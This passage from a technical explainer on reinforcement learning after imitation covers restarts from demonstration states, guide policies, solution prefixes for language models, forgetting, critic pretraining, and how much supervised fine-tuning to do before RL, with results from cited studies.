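so every four extra links cut the limit to a third. At $H = 600$ the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, even though the policy falls at least 75 units of reward short of the best one.

This is the exact gradient, so extra rollouts can't fix the problem. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, which rules out the usual methods for escaping flat regions. The result applies only to methods that follow the gradient, but algorithms designed to explore unfamiliar situations can solve the chain in reasonable time. Starting some rollouts near the reward also helps, because a learner one step from the end will soon find the right action by chance.

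### Restarting from points along a demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, turned this into a training method. They recorded one demonstration of the Atari game, where the player explores a long series of rooms full of traps, and started the learner just before the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point, they moved the starting point a little earlier. The learner trained only on the game's score, not on the demonstrator's actions.

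The first test of the idea was a simple cliff walk, where one action moves forward and the other falls off. Like the twenty-junction maze, it has a single reward at the end of a long run of correct choices. The learner works backward from the end, so it only has to learn one new step at a time. The total effort then grows with the square of the walk's length instead of doubling with each added step.

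On Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration scored 71,500 and the trained policy scored 74,500. The policy collected extra diamonds and used a reappearing key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. A policy that started by copying the demonstration could also have found these with enough exploration, but this method never trained the learner to follow the demonstrated route.

The method needs a simulator that can restore any saved moment. This run took 128 graphics processors two weeks, so it wasn't repeated to check how reliable the result was. The policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

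*DeepMimic* (2018) used a simpler version in character animation. It trained simulated bodies to reproduce recorded movements such as backflips, and started each rollout at a random moment in the recording, a method called *reference state initialization*. The learner was still imitating, because the reward favored matching the recorded motion, but it had to discover which muscle-like forces would produce that motion.

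Without these varied starts, the character never learned the backflip and only made a small backward hop while staying upright. Its total reward was still similar to that of the policy that learned the flip. A reward curve may therefore not show that a learner never practiced the hard part, so someone has to look at the rollouts.

*DiffMimic* (2023) trains similar characters with a simulator that supplies gradients directly. In its experiments, adding random starts cut the samples needed for a backflip from 14.9 million to 3.8 million, and for walking from 7.9 million to 1.6 million. However, training with random starts but without the method's other components failed to converge.

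### Letting another policy play the opening

A real robot can't be reset instantly to a saved state, but another policy can take it there. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a fixed *guide policy* controls the first part of each rollout and the learner controls the rest. As the learner improves, the guide's part gets shorter, until the learner controls the whole rollout.

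The guide only has to reach useful situations, and its actions there can be wrong. Uchendu and colleagues assume that the guide visits every situation the best policy visits, at least a constant fraction as often. Under that assumption, they prove that the number of samples needed by a learner with very simple random exploration grows polynomially with the length of the task. Without the guide, the number can grow exponentially.

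One experiment tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift objects, using guides trained to imitate different numbers of demonstrations. With only 20 demonstrations, the guide alone lifted an object 19% of the time. QT-Opt, an RL method, failed completely even with the demonstrations in its training data, but reached 91% with the guide. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method scored between 92% and 95%, so the guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

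It is less clear whether the handover point has to move backward gradually. Salimans and Chen found a gradual schedule vital on Montezuma's Revenge. In the grasping experiments, choosing the handover point at random led to slower learning at first but about the same final performance. On a medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps, the gradual schedule scored 87 and the random one 56. The order of handover points probably matters more on long tasks, where a learner that takes over at a random early point still has little chance of reaching the reward.

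*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that moving the handover point suddenly from one stage to the next can disrupt learning so badly that the policy loses what it had learned. A bad guide can also be worse than no guide. If it stands still at the entrance to a maze, for example, the learner gets no useful practice until the guide's turn gets shorter.

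### Giving a language model the start of a solution

A language model's situation is the text so far, so it can practice from a later point simply by receiving part of a solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, did this with mathematics problems that the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Their procedure was:

1. Take a written solution, usually by a human, and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
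2. Give the model each opening section, with an instruction to continue from it, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Run GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and the same problems with their openings.

The opening serves only as part of the prompt. The model never trains to reproduce it, so its updates come entirely from text it wrote itself.

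The table compares this with ordinary RL and with two ways of using the solutions for SFT. The hard problems are the training problems, and HMMT is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems: pass@1 | Hard problems: pass@16 | HMMT 2025: pass@1 | HMMT 2025: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
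| POPE on hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| SFT on openings plus the model's own correct completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |
| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| POPE on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, POPE beat ordinary RL by just two points of pass@1 but ten points of pass@16. Its advantage was much larger when the training set also contained easy problems, as most training sets do. With ordinary RL, the model then improved mainly on problems it could already solve and stalled on the rest, an effect called *ray interference*. The openings largely prevented this by letting the model earn some reward on the hard problems too.

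The SFT comparison is useful because it uses the same openings that POPE puts in the prompt. Training the model to reproduce them left it far behind ordinary RL. But *POPE* first describes the two SFT baselines as SFT followed by RL, then presents RL after SFT as a further experiment, so the scores in the table may come from SFT alone.

Qu and colleagues got a clearer result when they ran RL from the model fine-tuned on openings and completions. It solved far fewer hard problems than the model trained with POPE, and its entropy collapsed early and stayed low. Unlike practicing from these solutions, copying them narrowed the model's behavior. However, the experiment covered only one small model and one SFT recipe. Human solutions are also written very differently from the model's own reasoning, so demonstrations closer to its style might do less damage.

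Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps the model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over earlier steps while continuing a solution, and so also practices in situations it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. It got better at problems with openings but worse at the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts. The method relies on the model being able to follow the opening, so it may fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks.

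All these methods can help explain why starting from imitation works. If a control learner trained without imitation does as well when it starts in the same situations, imitation probably helped by bringing the learner to those situations. If the control still does worse, the copied actions also helped.

### Forgetting skills before they are needed

A policy can begin RL with a useful skill and lose it before reaching the situations that require it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into *close* situations, which the learner meets from the start, and *far* ones, which it reaches only after doing well on the close ones. The same network weights control behavior in both, so early updates that improve the policy on close situations also change what it does in far ones. Because the learner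 isn't visiting the far situations, it receives no reward there that could correct the damage.

This can happen even if the demonstrations cover the whole task. A clone makes small errors that build up over a rollout, so it visits far situations much less often than the demonstrator did. In NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons, Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network trained to imitate 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-programmed bot. The clone scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Under plain RL, its score fell and never recovered. RL with a penalty for moving away from the clone raised the score to more than 10,000.

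In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that had learned only the part of the game from Room 7 onward was then trained on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped while it was learning the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps it began to reach Room 7 again and partly relearned it, but it never regained its original success rate. On a four-stage robot task, a policy that already knew the last two stages learned no faster than one with random weights, because it forgot what it knew.

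The overall learning curve may not show at first that a skill is fading. In NetHack the total score fell early, but in Montezuma's Revenge the runs with and without protection looked alike until the learner reached Room 7, although the skill had been fading for millions of steps. Test rollouts that start in far situations can catch the fading if they are run from the first update onward. Wołczyk and colleagues ran such tests in NetHack, starting them where AutoAscend had first entered a particular level.

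Two of the remedies they tested add nearly the same penalty to the RL loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart their action probabilities are. *Kickstarting*, a form of KL penalty, takes the situations $s$ from the learner's current rollouts, while *replay* takes them from stored data, which can include distant situations the learner hasn't reached yet.

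Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the clone was decent everywhere and mainly needed to keep the ability it had. But it poorly preserved one late skill, solving the game's box-pushing puzzles, because early rollouts contained no such puzzles. Replay preserved that skill better. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, kickstarting failed completely because it made the learner copy the starting policy in early situations where that policy performed badly. Replay protected only the later skills, which left the learner free to change its behavior in those early situations. With replay, the learner completed all four stages of the robot task 80% of the time.

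The KL penalty that protected later skills in the Minecraft runs probably worked the same way as kickstarting. Either remedy can also preserve bad habits, so it makes sense to apply it only where the starting policy is worth keeping. Wołczyk and colleagues didn't test models with more than a billion parameters, and it's still uncertain how severe this kind of forgetting is in large language models.

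### Starting with a bad value estimate

Many RL methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward the policy will earn from each situation. The advantage of an action is then roughly

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Cloning supplies a policy but no critic. Suppose a good move raises the true chance of success from 50% to 60%. An accurate critic gives it an advantage of 0.1. An untrained critic might predict 0.7 before the move and 0.2 after it, for an advantage of −0.5, and training would then make the good move less likely.

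Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy to a medium level of performance, replaced its critic with a random one and continued RL. The policy's performance then fell as it forgot what it had learned.

A critic trained for the wrong purpose can do similar harm. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples of step-by-step reasoning, then applied PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic. Following usual practice, they initialized the critic from a *reward model*, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network gives unfinished answers low scores, so its predictions tend to rise as an answer gets longer. Each step then looks like an improvement, and these false gains add up most for the earliest tokens. Training favored early tokens so strongly that answers became much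 shorter, and the model lost the long reasoning that SFT had taught it.

Their remedy, *value pretraining*, trains the critic before the policy changes at all:

1. Freeze the policy and sample answers from it.
2. Train the critic to predict the final reward of each answer from every point along the way.
3. Stop when the critic's error levels off, then begin RL with both networks.

With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems, and value pretraining raised this to 29.4%. Using separate settings for training the critic and for computing the policy's advantages raised it further, to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%, so value pretraining alone wasn't enough for PPO to beat it. Too much value pretraining may also hurt. After 100 steps of RL, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150.

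The earlier *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a much smaller effect, with the critic's starting weights affecting stability early in PPO training but making little difference to where it converged. Answer length may explain the disagreement, because small errors can add up over more steps in long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also argue that a stronger starting policy has more performance to lose.

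Recent work has refined value pretraining for larger models. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a single starting policy produces few long, correct answers, so the critic learns little about them. They train the critic on answers from policies of different strengths. They also found that the critic's new output layer produced such large gradients that a standard limit on update size left the rest of the network almost unchanged, so they raised the limit from 1 to 10. On a 397-billion-parameter model, their full method averaged 87.3% across five benchmarks, against 85.1% for a modern version of GRPO, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of value pretraining.

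A bad critic usually makes performance drop right after RL begins, even in situations the policy practices constantly. In language models, a bad critic can also make answers suddenly shorter. With forgetting, the policy may keep improving in familiar situations while it gets worse in the ones it no longer reaches. To tell the two problems apart, one can return to the starting policy, train only the critic for a while, and run RL again. If the drop disappears, the critic was the cause. This happened in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where the model's answers stopped shrinking after value pretraining.

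A KL penalty or replay can slow the damage from a bad critic, but the advantage estimates will still be wrong until the critic improves. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic, but a model trained with it can still lose skills that its rollouts don't exercise.

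## Deciding how long to imitate before reinforcement learning begins

GRPO avoids critic errors because it has no critic, but it learns only when attempts at the same task earn different rewards. A little imitation helps by making the first successes possible. Too much can undo this benefit, because the policy increasingly concentrates its probability on what the demonstrator did. Researchers therefore have to choose which checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in the imitation stage, to start RL from. The checkpoint with the highest score is often a poor choice.

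### How repetition narrows a policy

Behavioral cloning reaches its lowest loss when the policy's probabilities match how often each action occurs in the demonstrations. Suppose a mathematics problem has four good opening steps, and the base model gives each a probability of 25%, for an entropy of 2 bits. If the data contain many solutions that use all four openings equally often, the loss is lowest when the policy keeps that split. If the data contain a single solution, the loss is lowest when the policy puts all the probability on that solution's opening, which reduces the entropy to zero. Each further pass through the data, called an *epoch*, brings the policy closer to that point.

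*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that first picks a solution strategy and then writes an answer. Once SFT has fully converged, only strategies that appear in the demonstrations have nonzero probability. RL in the same setup strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, whether or not it was demonstrated. Real SFT stops well before convergence, so strategies missing from the demonstrations become rare but can still occur.

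Longer imitation can mean training on more demonstrations or making more passes through the same ones. Repeating the same demonstrations mostly narrows the policy's range of behavior. New demonstrations can also narrow it, but they can widen it too by introducing new ways of acting.

### When most groups carry no signal

Suppose the policy solves a task with probability $p$, and GRPO samples $g$ independent attempts with rewards of 0 or 1. If a fraction $\bar r$ of the group succeeds, the variance of the rewards within that group is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. Across all the groups one might draw, $\bar r$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/g$, so the expected variance within a group is

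$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r(1-\bar r)] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{g}\right) = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

When rewards are pass/fail, the expected reward variance within a group of G attempts is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), where p is the success rate. For groups of eight, this is 0.219 at a success rate of 50% and 0.017 at 2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) uses the formula to explain why too much SFT can spoil later RL.

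The chance of a tied group, in which every attempt earns the same reward, is $(1-p)^g + p^g$. On a hard task the second term is negligible, and setting the first to one half gives the success rate below which most groups tie:

$$p^* \approx 1 - 2^{-1/g}$$

When the success rate is below 8.3%, most groups of eight rollouts tie because every attempt fails. The threshold is 4.2% for groups of sixteen and 2.1% for groups of thirty-two, so doubling the number of rollouts only halves it. Most groups of eight also tie when the success rate is above 91.7%, because every attempt succeeds.

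Crossing the threshold slows learning but doesn't stop it. At a success rate of 2%, 15% of groups of eight still contain both a success and a failure. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success among eight attempts a large advantage of 2.65. The vanishing-gradient theorem by Razin and colleagues concerns the gradient before this rescaling. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and samples replacements, which requires extra rollouts but keeps the batch full.

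The success rate in these formulas belongs to one task, and an average over tasks can mislead badly. For the earlier policy that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, the mean of 50% would give a variance of 0.219, when the variance within every task is really zero. In general, the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks equals

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean success rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is how much success varies between tasks. A mean success rate therefore always gives the most optimistic estimate of the signal.

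### A case where more SFT made RL worse

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and a reward only when a program passed all its tests. They used three random seeds and tracked progress on 40 separate problems from HumanEval+, a standard coding benchmark.

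The table gives averages over the seeds. Entropy is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The peak score comes from quick tests during training with 20 samples per problem, while the other scores use 128 samples per problem.

| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
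| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

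On the Qwen model, more SFT raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187, but the peak during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481. In every seed, the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst start for GRPO. The DeepSeek model did not show this inversion. Its four starts finished with similar results, and its pass@1 was always at least four times the 8.3% threshold.

In the last column, which uses more samples per problem, the gap between Qwen's shallowest and deepest starts after RL is smaller, at 0.597 against 0.553, and the best start is the one with 1.9 epochs. All five Qwen checkpoints have a lower pass@10 after RL than before it, so GRPO seems to have hurt them on this measure, most of all the one with the most SFT. It isn't clear why the quick tests favored the one-epoch start so much more.

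Aphale and Liu also tried two remedies, with one seed each. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 during GRPO, the only strength they tested, lowered the peak from 0.824 to 0.684 for the one-epoch start and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the 5.8-epoch start. The other remedy, label smoothing, spreads a tenth of the training target evenly over the whole vocabulary so that SFT can't push any token's probability to 1. It raised the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 before RL to 0.600, the highest in the study, but the peak pass@10 during GRPO was 0.214, the lowest.

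### Does low entropy explain the decline?

Aphale and Liu propose a cycle with five stages:

1. Long SFT lowers the policy's entropy.
2. Rollouts on the same task become near copies, and success falls toward zero.
3. Rewards within a group stop differing.
4. The gradient vanishes, so the policy can't move toward correct solutions.
5. Leftover momentum and weight decay in the optimizer erode the policy further, and the cycle repeats.

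Their evidence comes mainly from one seed of a Qwen model that began RL after 5.8 epochs of imitation. Its pass@1 fell from 0.187 before RL to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. At that final success rate, 85% of groups would tie, but they calculated this from average success on the test problems rather than by counting ties among the training problems.

The timing doesn't fit this account well. The same formula estimates that only 19% of groups tied at the start and 49% at step 50, so more than half of the fall in pass@1 came before most groups were tying, when GRPO still had plenty of usable feedback. The true percentages were probably higher, because these are calculated from averages, but that still leaves unexplained why the policy got worse while it had usable feedback.

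Tied rewards alone can't explain the drop in pass@10, because a zero gradient doesn't change the policy. Momentum could keep changing it, but only for a few dozen steps. If GRPO used the same weight decay as SFT, the decay would have shrunk the weights by less than one part in a million over the whole run. The policy also can't have been frozen, because pass@10 partly recovered, rising from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

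The rollouts also differed from one another. At step 200, the policy's pass@1 was 0.020 and its pass@10 was 0.176. Pass@10 would have been only 0.020 if the policy had given the same answer every time it saw a problem, and 0.183 if every problem had the same 2% chance of success on each attempt. The policy was failing in many different ways, with its few successes scattered across the problems.

The label-smoothed start gives a further reason for doubt. Its pass@1 was 0.600, so it should have had few ties, and it had the highest entropy in the study, yet it did worst. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, since smoothing adds probability to useless tokens as well as useful ones. That may be true, but in their explanation smoothing also lowers the chance of a correct answer, whereas the measured pass@1 more than tripled.

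The entropy measurement covers only the first token after the prompt, while answers run to hundreds of tokens. A warm-up stage had already taught every checkpoint to open its answers in a fixed format, so the measured entropy may partly reflect how consistently the model follows that format.

Low entropy alone therefore doesn't explain why success fell. The experiment is decent evidence that repeating a small dataset many times can produce a worse start for RL, at least for one 3-billion-parameter model, but it can't separate the effect of entropy from that of anything else that changes over those epochs. Across the 15 Qwen runs, the rank correlation with the peak was 0.69 for entropy before RL, −0.75 for pass@1, and −0.75 for expected reward variance. If too little variance at the start caused the failure, that last correlation should be positive.

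A more direct test would replace tied groups until every full batch contained only mixed ones. If the deep checkpoint then trained well, missing signal was the cause. If it still declined, a more likely cause would be the learning rate, cut-off answers or some other fault in the updates.

### Better predictors than the SFT score

Kang and colleagues studied checkpoint choice on a much larger scale, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and over a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT examples and the number of epochs, ran GRPO from the resulting checkpoints, and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. For one set of Llama3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

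Training for too many epochs can raise a model's SFT score without raising its final score after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B, SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it. Data selection can have a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score fastest, because they were close to what the model already wrote, but led to a lower final score than training on a random mix.

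Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL, so always stopping after one pass would also be a mistake.

Pass@64 and *validation loss*, the behavioral cloning loss on demonstrations that the model hadn't trained on, both predicted the final ranking much better. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual result after RL, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

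| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Validation loss detects overconfidence that accuracy doesn't measure. If the model puts most of its probability on a different token and gives the demonstrator's next token only 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, nearly seven times as much as it would at 0.5. Accuracy can keep rising while this loss rises, because the model's most likely answer is right more often even as the alternatives get very little probability.

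Pass@64 is useful because it indicates how many tasks the policy can solve at all, and GRPO mostly turns solutions that the policy finds occasionally into ones it finds reliably. In Aphale and Liu's runs, pass@64 was hard to use because it varied only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the Qwen checkpoints, but it was still highest for the one-epoch start, which had the best peak.

Kang and colleagues left their Qwen3 runs out of these correlations because those models ended with similar scores whatever SFT they received. The strong correlations therefore come from two models on mathematics, and only from cases where the SFT recipe made a difference.

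### Stopping early or training to saturation

In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) recommend stopping imitation early. They found that a model can drift too far from the base model before ordinary overfitting begins, so validation loss may reveal the problem too late. Their stopping rules use entropy and self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers overlap with one another. On mathematical reasoning, the checkpoints with the most diverse answers led to better results after RL than those with the highest scores. Results were even better with a training loss they designed, which adapts to individual tokens and stretches of text so that the model can learn new patterns without losing the base model's behavior.

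Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, reached nearly the opposite advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 mathematics solutions, started RL from different points, and judged each point by its validation loss:

- Before the loss comes within 2% of its minimum, the model still has too much to learn from the demonstrations, and switching to RL is premature.
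- Within 2% of the minimum is the best time to switch for large or difficult datasets.
- Up to 10% above the minimum, after the loss has turned upward, can be best for small or easy datasets.
- Beyond 10%, further SFT reduces how much RL can add.

To compare these points, Ding and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and estimated the score it would approach with unlimited compute. On the full dataset, they estimated a ceiling of 81.1 points for an early switch and 85.7 for a switch near the minimum loss, which used fifteen times as much SFT compute. Both ceilings are extrapolations. SFT followed by RL had a measured score of 78.1, the highest among the several training methods they compared.

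Results on Llama3.2-3B support the same conclusion and don't depend on fitted ceilings. The model scored 2.2 points with RL alone, 67.1 with SFT alone, and 70.1 with SFT followed by RL. It needed the demonstrations, like the Minecraft player that couldn't find its first log. A very short SFT stage before RL didn't help and could make performance worse.

The two recommendations probably suit different amounts of data. A model can train for a long time on hundreds of thousands of varied solutions before it memorizes them, but with only 5,000 it starts seeing repeats after one short epoch. The model's starting ability also matters, because a model that can already solve a fair share of the problems has more to lose by drifting away from its own methods than one that can solve almost none.

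Ding and colleagues also used validation loss to compare datasets, which Kang and colleagues had ruled out because each dataset has its own style and difficulty. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring loss on one common set of 199 held-out solutions. Datasets that produced a lower minimum loss on this set tended to have higher estimated ceilings after RL, with a correlation of −0.90. But a common set favors datasets that resemble it, so it should be similar to the work the model will do in RL.

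### Changing what the model learns from each token

How long to imitate also depends on how SFT weights the demonstrated tokens. Ordinary SFT weights them all equally, including those in steps that the model would never generate by itself and that RL therefore won't train.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several SFT losses, each followed by identical RL. The rankings before and after RL often differed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that scored best after SFT scored worst after RL. That loss trained the model only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability. Pass@k with a large $k$ didn't always preserve the ranking either, so its excellent record in the experiments by Kang and colleagues may not carry over to comparisons between different losses.

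Their own method, PEAR, gives a token more weight if the learner would be likely to continue as the demonstrator did. For token $t$ in a demonstration of length $T$, the weight is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the learner, $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that wrote the demonstration, and $\gamma$ is just below 1. Suppose the demonstrator follows a certain step with two more that it takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, while the learner gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is 0.06 to 0.72, so the first step gets about a twelfth of its normal weight. There is little point in teaching the learner to enter a line of reasoning that it can't continue. Over thousands of tokens the product would swing wildly, so PEAR limits how much any one token can change it.

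The table shows success rates on a different collection of logic puzzles from the one used for SFT. The models in all three columns went through the same kind of RL on the new puzzles.

| Model | RL without SFT | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

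Ordinary SFT clearly helped here, and PEAR helped more. The gains on mathematics were smaller, usually four to six points of average pass@1, except for a model that DeepSeek had already trained on its own reasoning. PEAR raised that model's average from 14% to 39%. Ordinary SFT followed by GRPO had left it at 1% on AIME 2024, so some of the difference may be due to damage from the baseline SFT. Weighting each token only by the probability the learner assigned to it, ignoring later tokens, lowered scores for three of the four Qwen3 models.

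PEAR needs the demonstrator's token probabilities, which may be unavailable for a closed model. Zhang and colleagues found that probabilities from a related model worked almost as well. But such substitutes are of little use for human demonstrations, because nobody knows what probability a person gave to each word.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each token in SFT using a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. DFT, a simpler earlier method, weights each token by the probability that the model currently gives it. Tokens that start out likely get bigger updates, become likelier still, and soon take up nearly all of the training, while unlikely ones count for less and less. PriFT avoids this loop by computing the weights only once, from the frozen copy. One version uses the copy's probability for each token as its weight. The other keeps a token only if that token and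 all the options no likelier than it together make up at least half of the copy's probability.

The results on Qwen3-8B-Base show how misleading an SFT score can be. Accuracy is the average over 16 attempts at each problem in five mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
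| PriFT, by probability | 36.7% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT, by rank | 39.2% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT began RL 13 points ahead of ordinary SFT but finished 3 points behind. PriFT gave the best accuracy, but ordinary SFT matched it on pass@16, so ordinary SFT hadn't ruined the model's ability to find varied solutions. PriFT may also ignore what SFT was supposed to add if the demonstrations teach something the original model knows little about, because the important tokens start out unlikely.

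### Is entropy something a policy spends?

The case for watching entropy goes beyond SFT. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple curve links a policy's entropy $H$ during RL to its performance $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to runs with a particular model and dataset. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, for example, performance is 0.41 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.6 at an entropy of zero. On this view, RL gains reward by reducing entropy, so performance stops improving when entropy reaches zero, at a ceiling of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates on the tokens that reduce entropy fastest.

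The ceiling in the formula doesn't include the starting entropy, so starting with low entropy doesn't by itself imply low final performance, although Aphale and Liu cite the work as if it did. Extra SFT that lowers the starting entropy would lower the ceiling only if it also changed $a$ or $b$ for the worse, and one can learn that only by running RL.

Some loss of entropy is a normal result of successful learning. In the maze with four exits, a policy that has learned to turn right 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits at each junction and earns nearly the maximum reward. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found that most of the fall in language models' entropy came from tokens with positive advantages, as RL made successful behavior more likely.

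They also showed that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before RL. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy hovered around that level, and it ended higher than in a run without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions, so entropy is a poor general measure of how well a run is going.

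Low entropy also isn't enough to judge whether imitation was worthwhile. In *E3-TIR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to use search engines and run code, and saw entropy collapse late in RL after SFT. SFT followed by RL still scored about one point higher on average than RL without SFT for all three models they tested. Their method, which mixes pieces of demonstrations into the rollouts, beat both, so the collapse may have hurt performance somewhat. In the *POPE* experiments, where entropy collapsed early, the fine-tuned start did much worse.

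Sampling temperature complicates the comparison further. Temperature divides the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, a 99 to 1 split becomes 91 to 9, and its entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.44 bits without any retraining. A policy that looks too narrow at one temperature may explore well enough at another. Aphale and Liu sampled only at a temperature of 1, so we can't tell from their runs whether a higher one would have helped.

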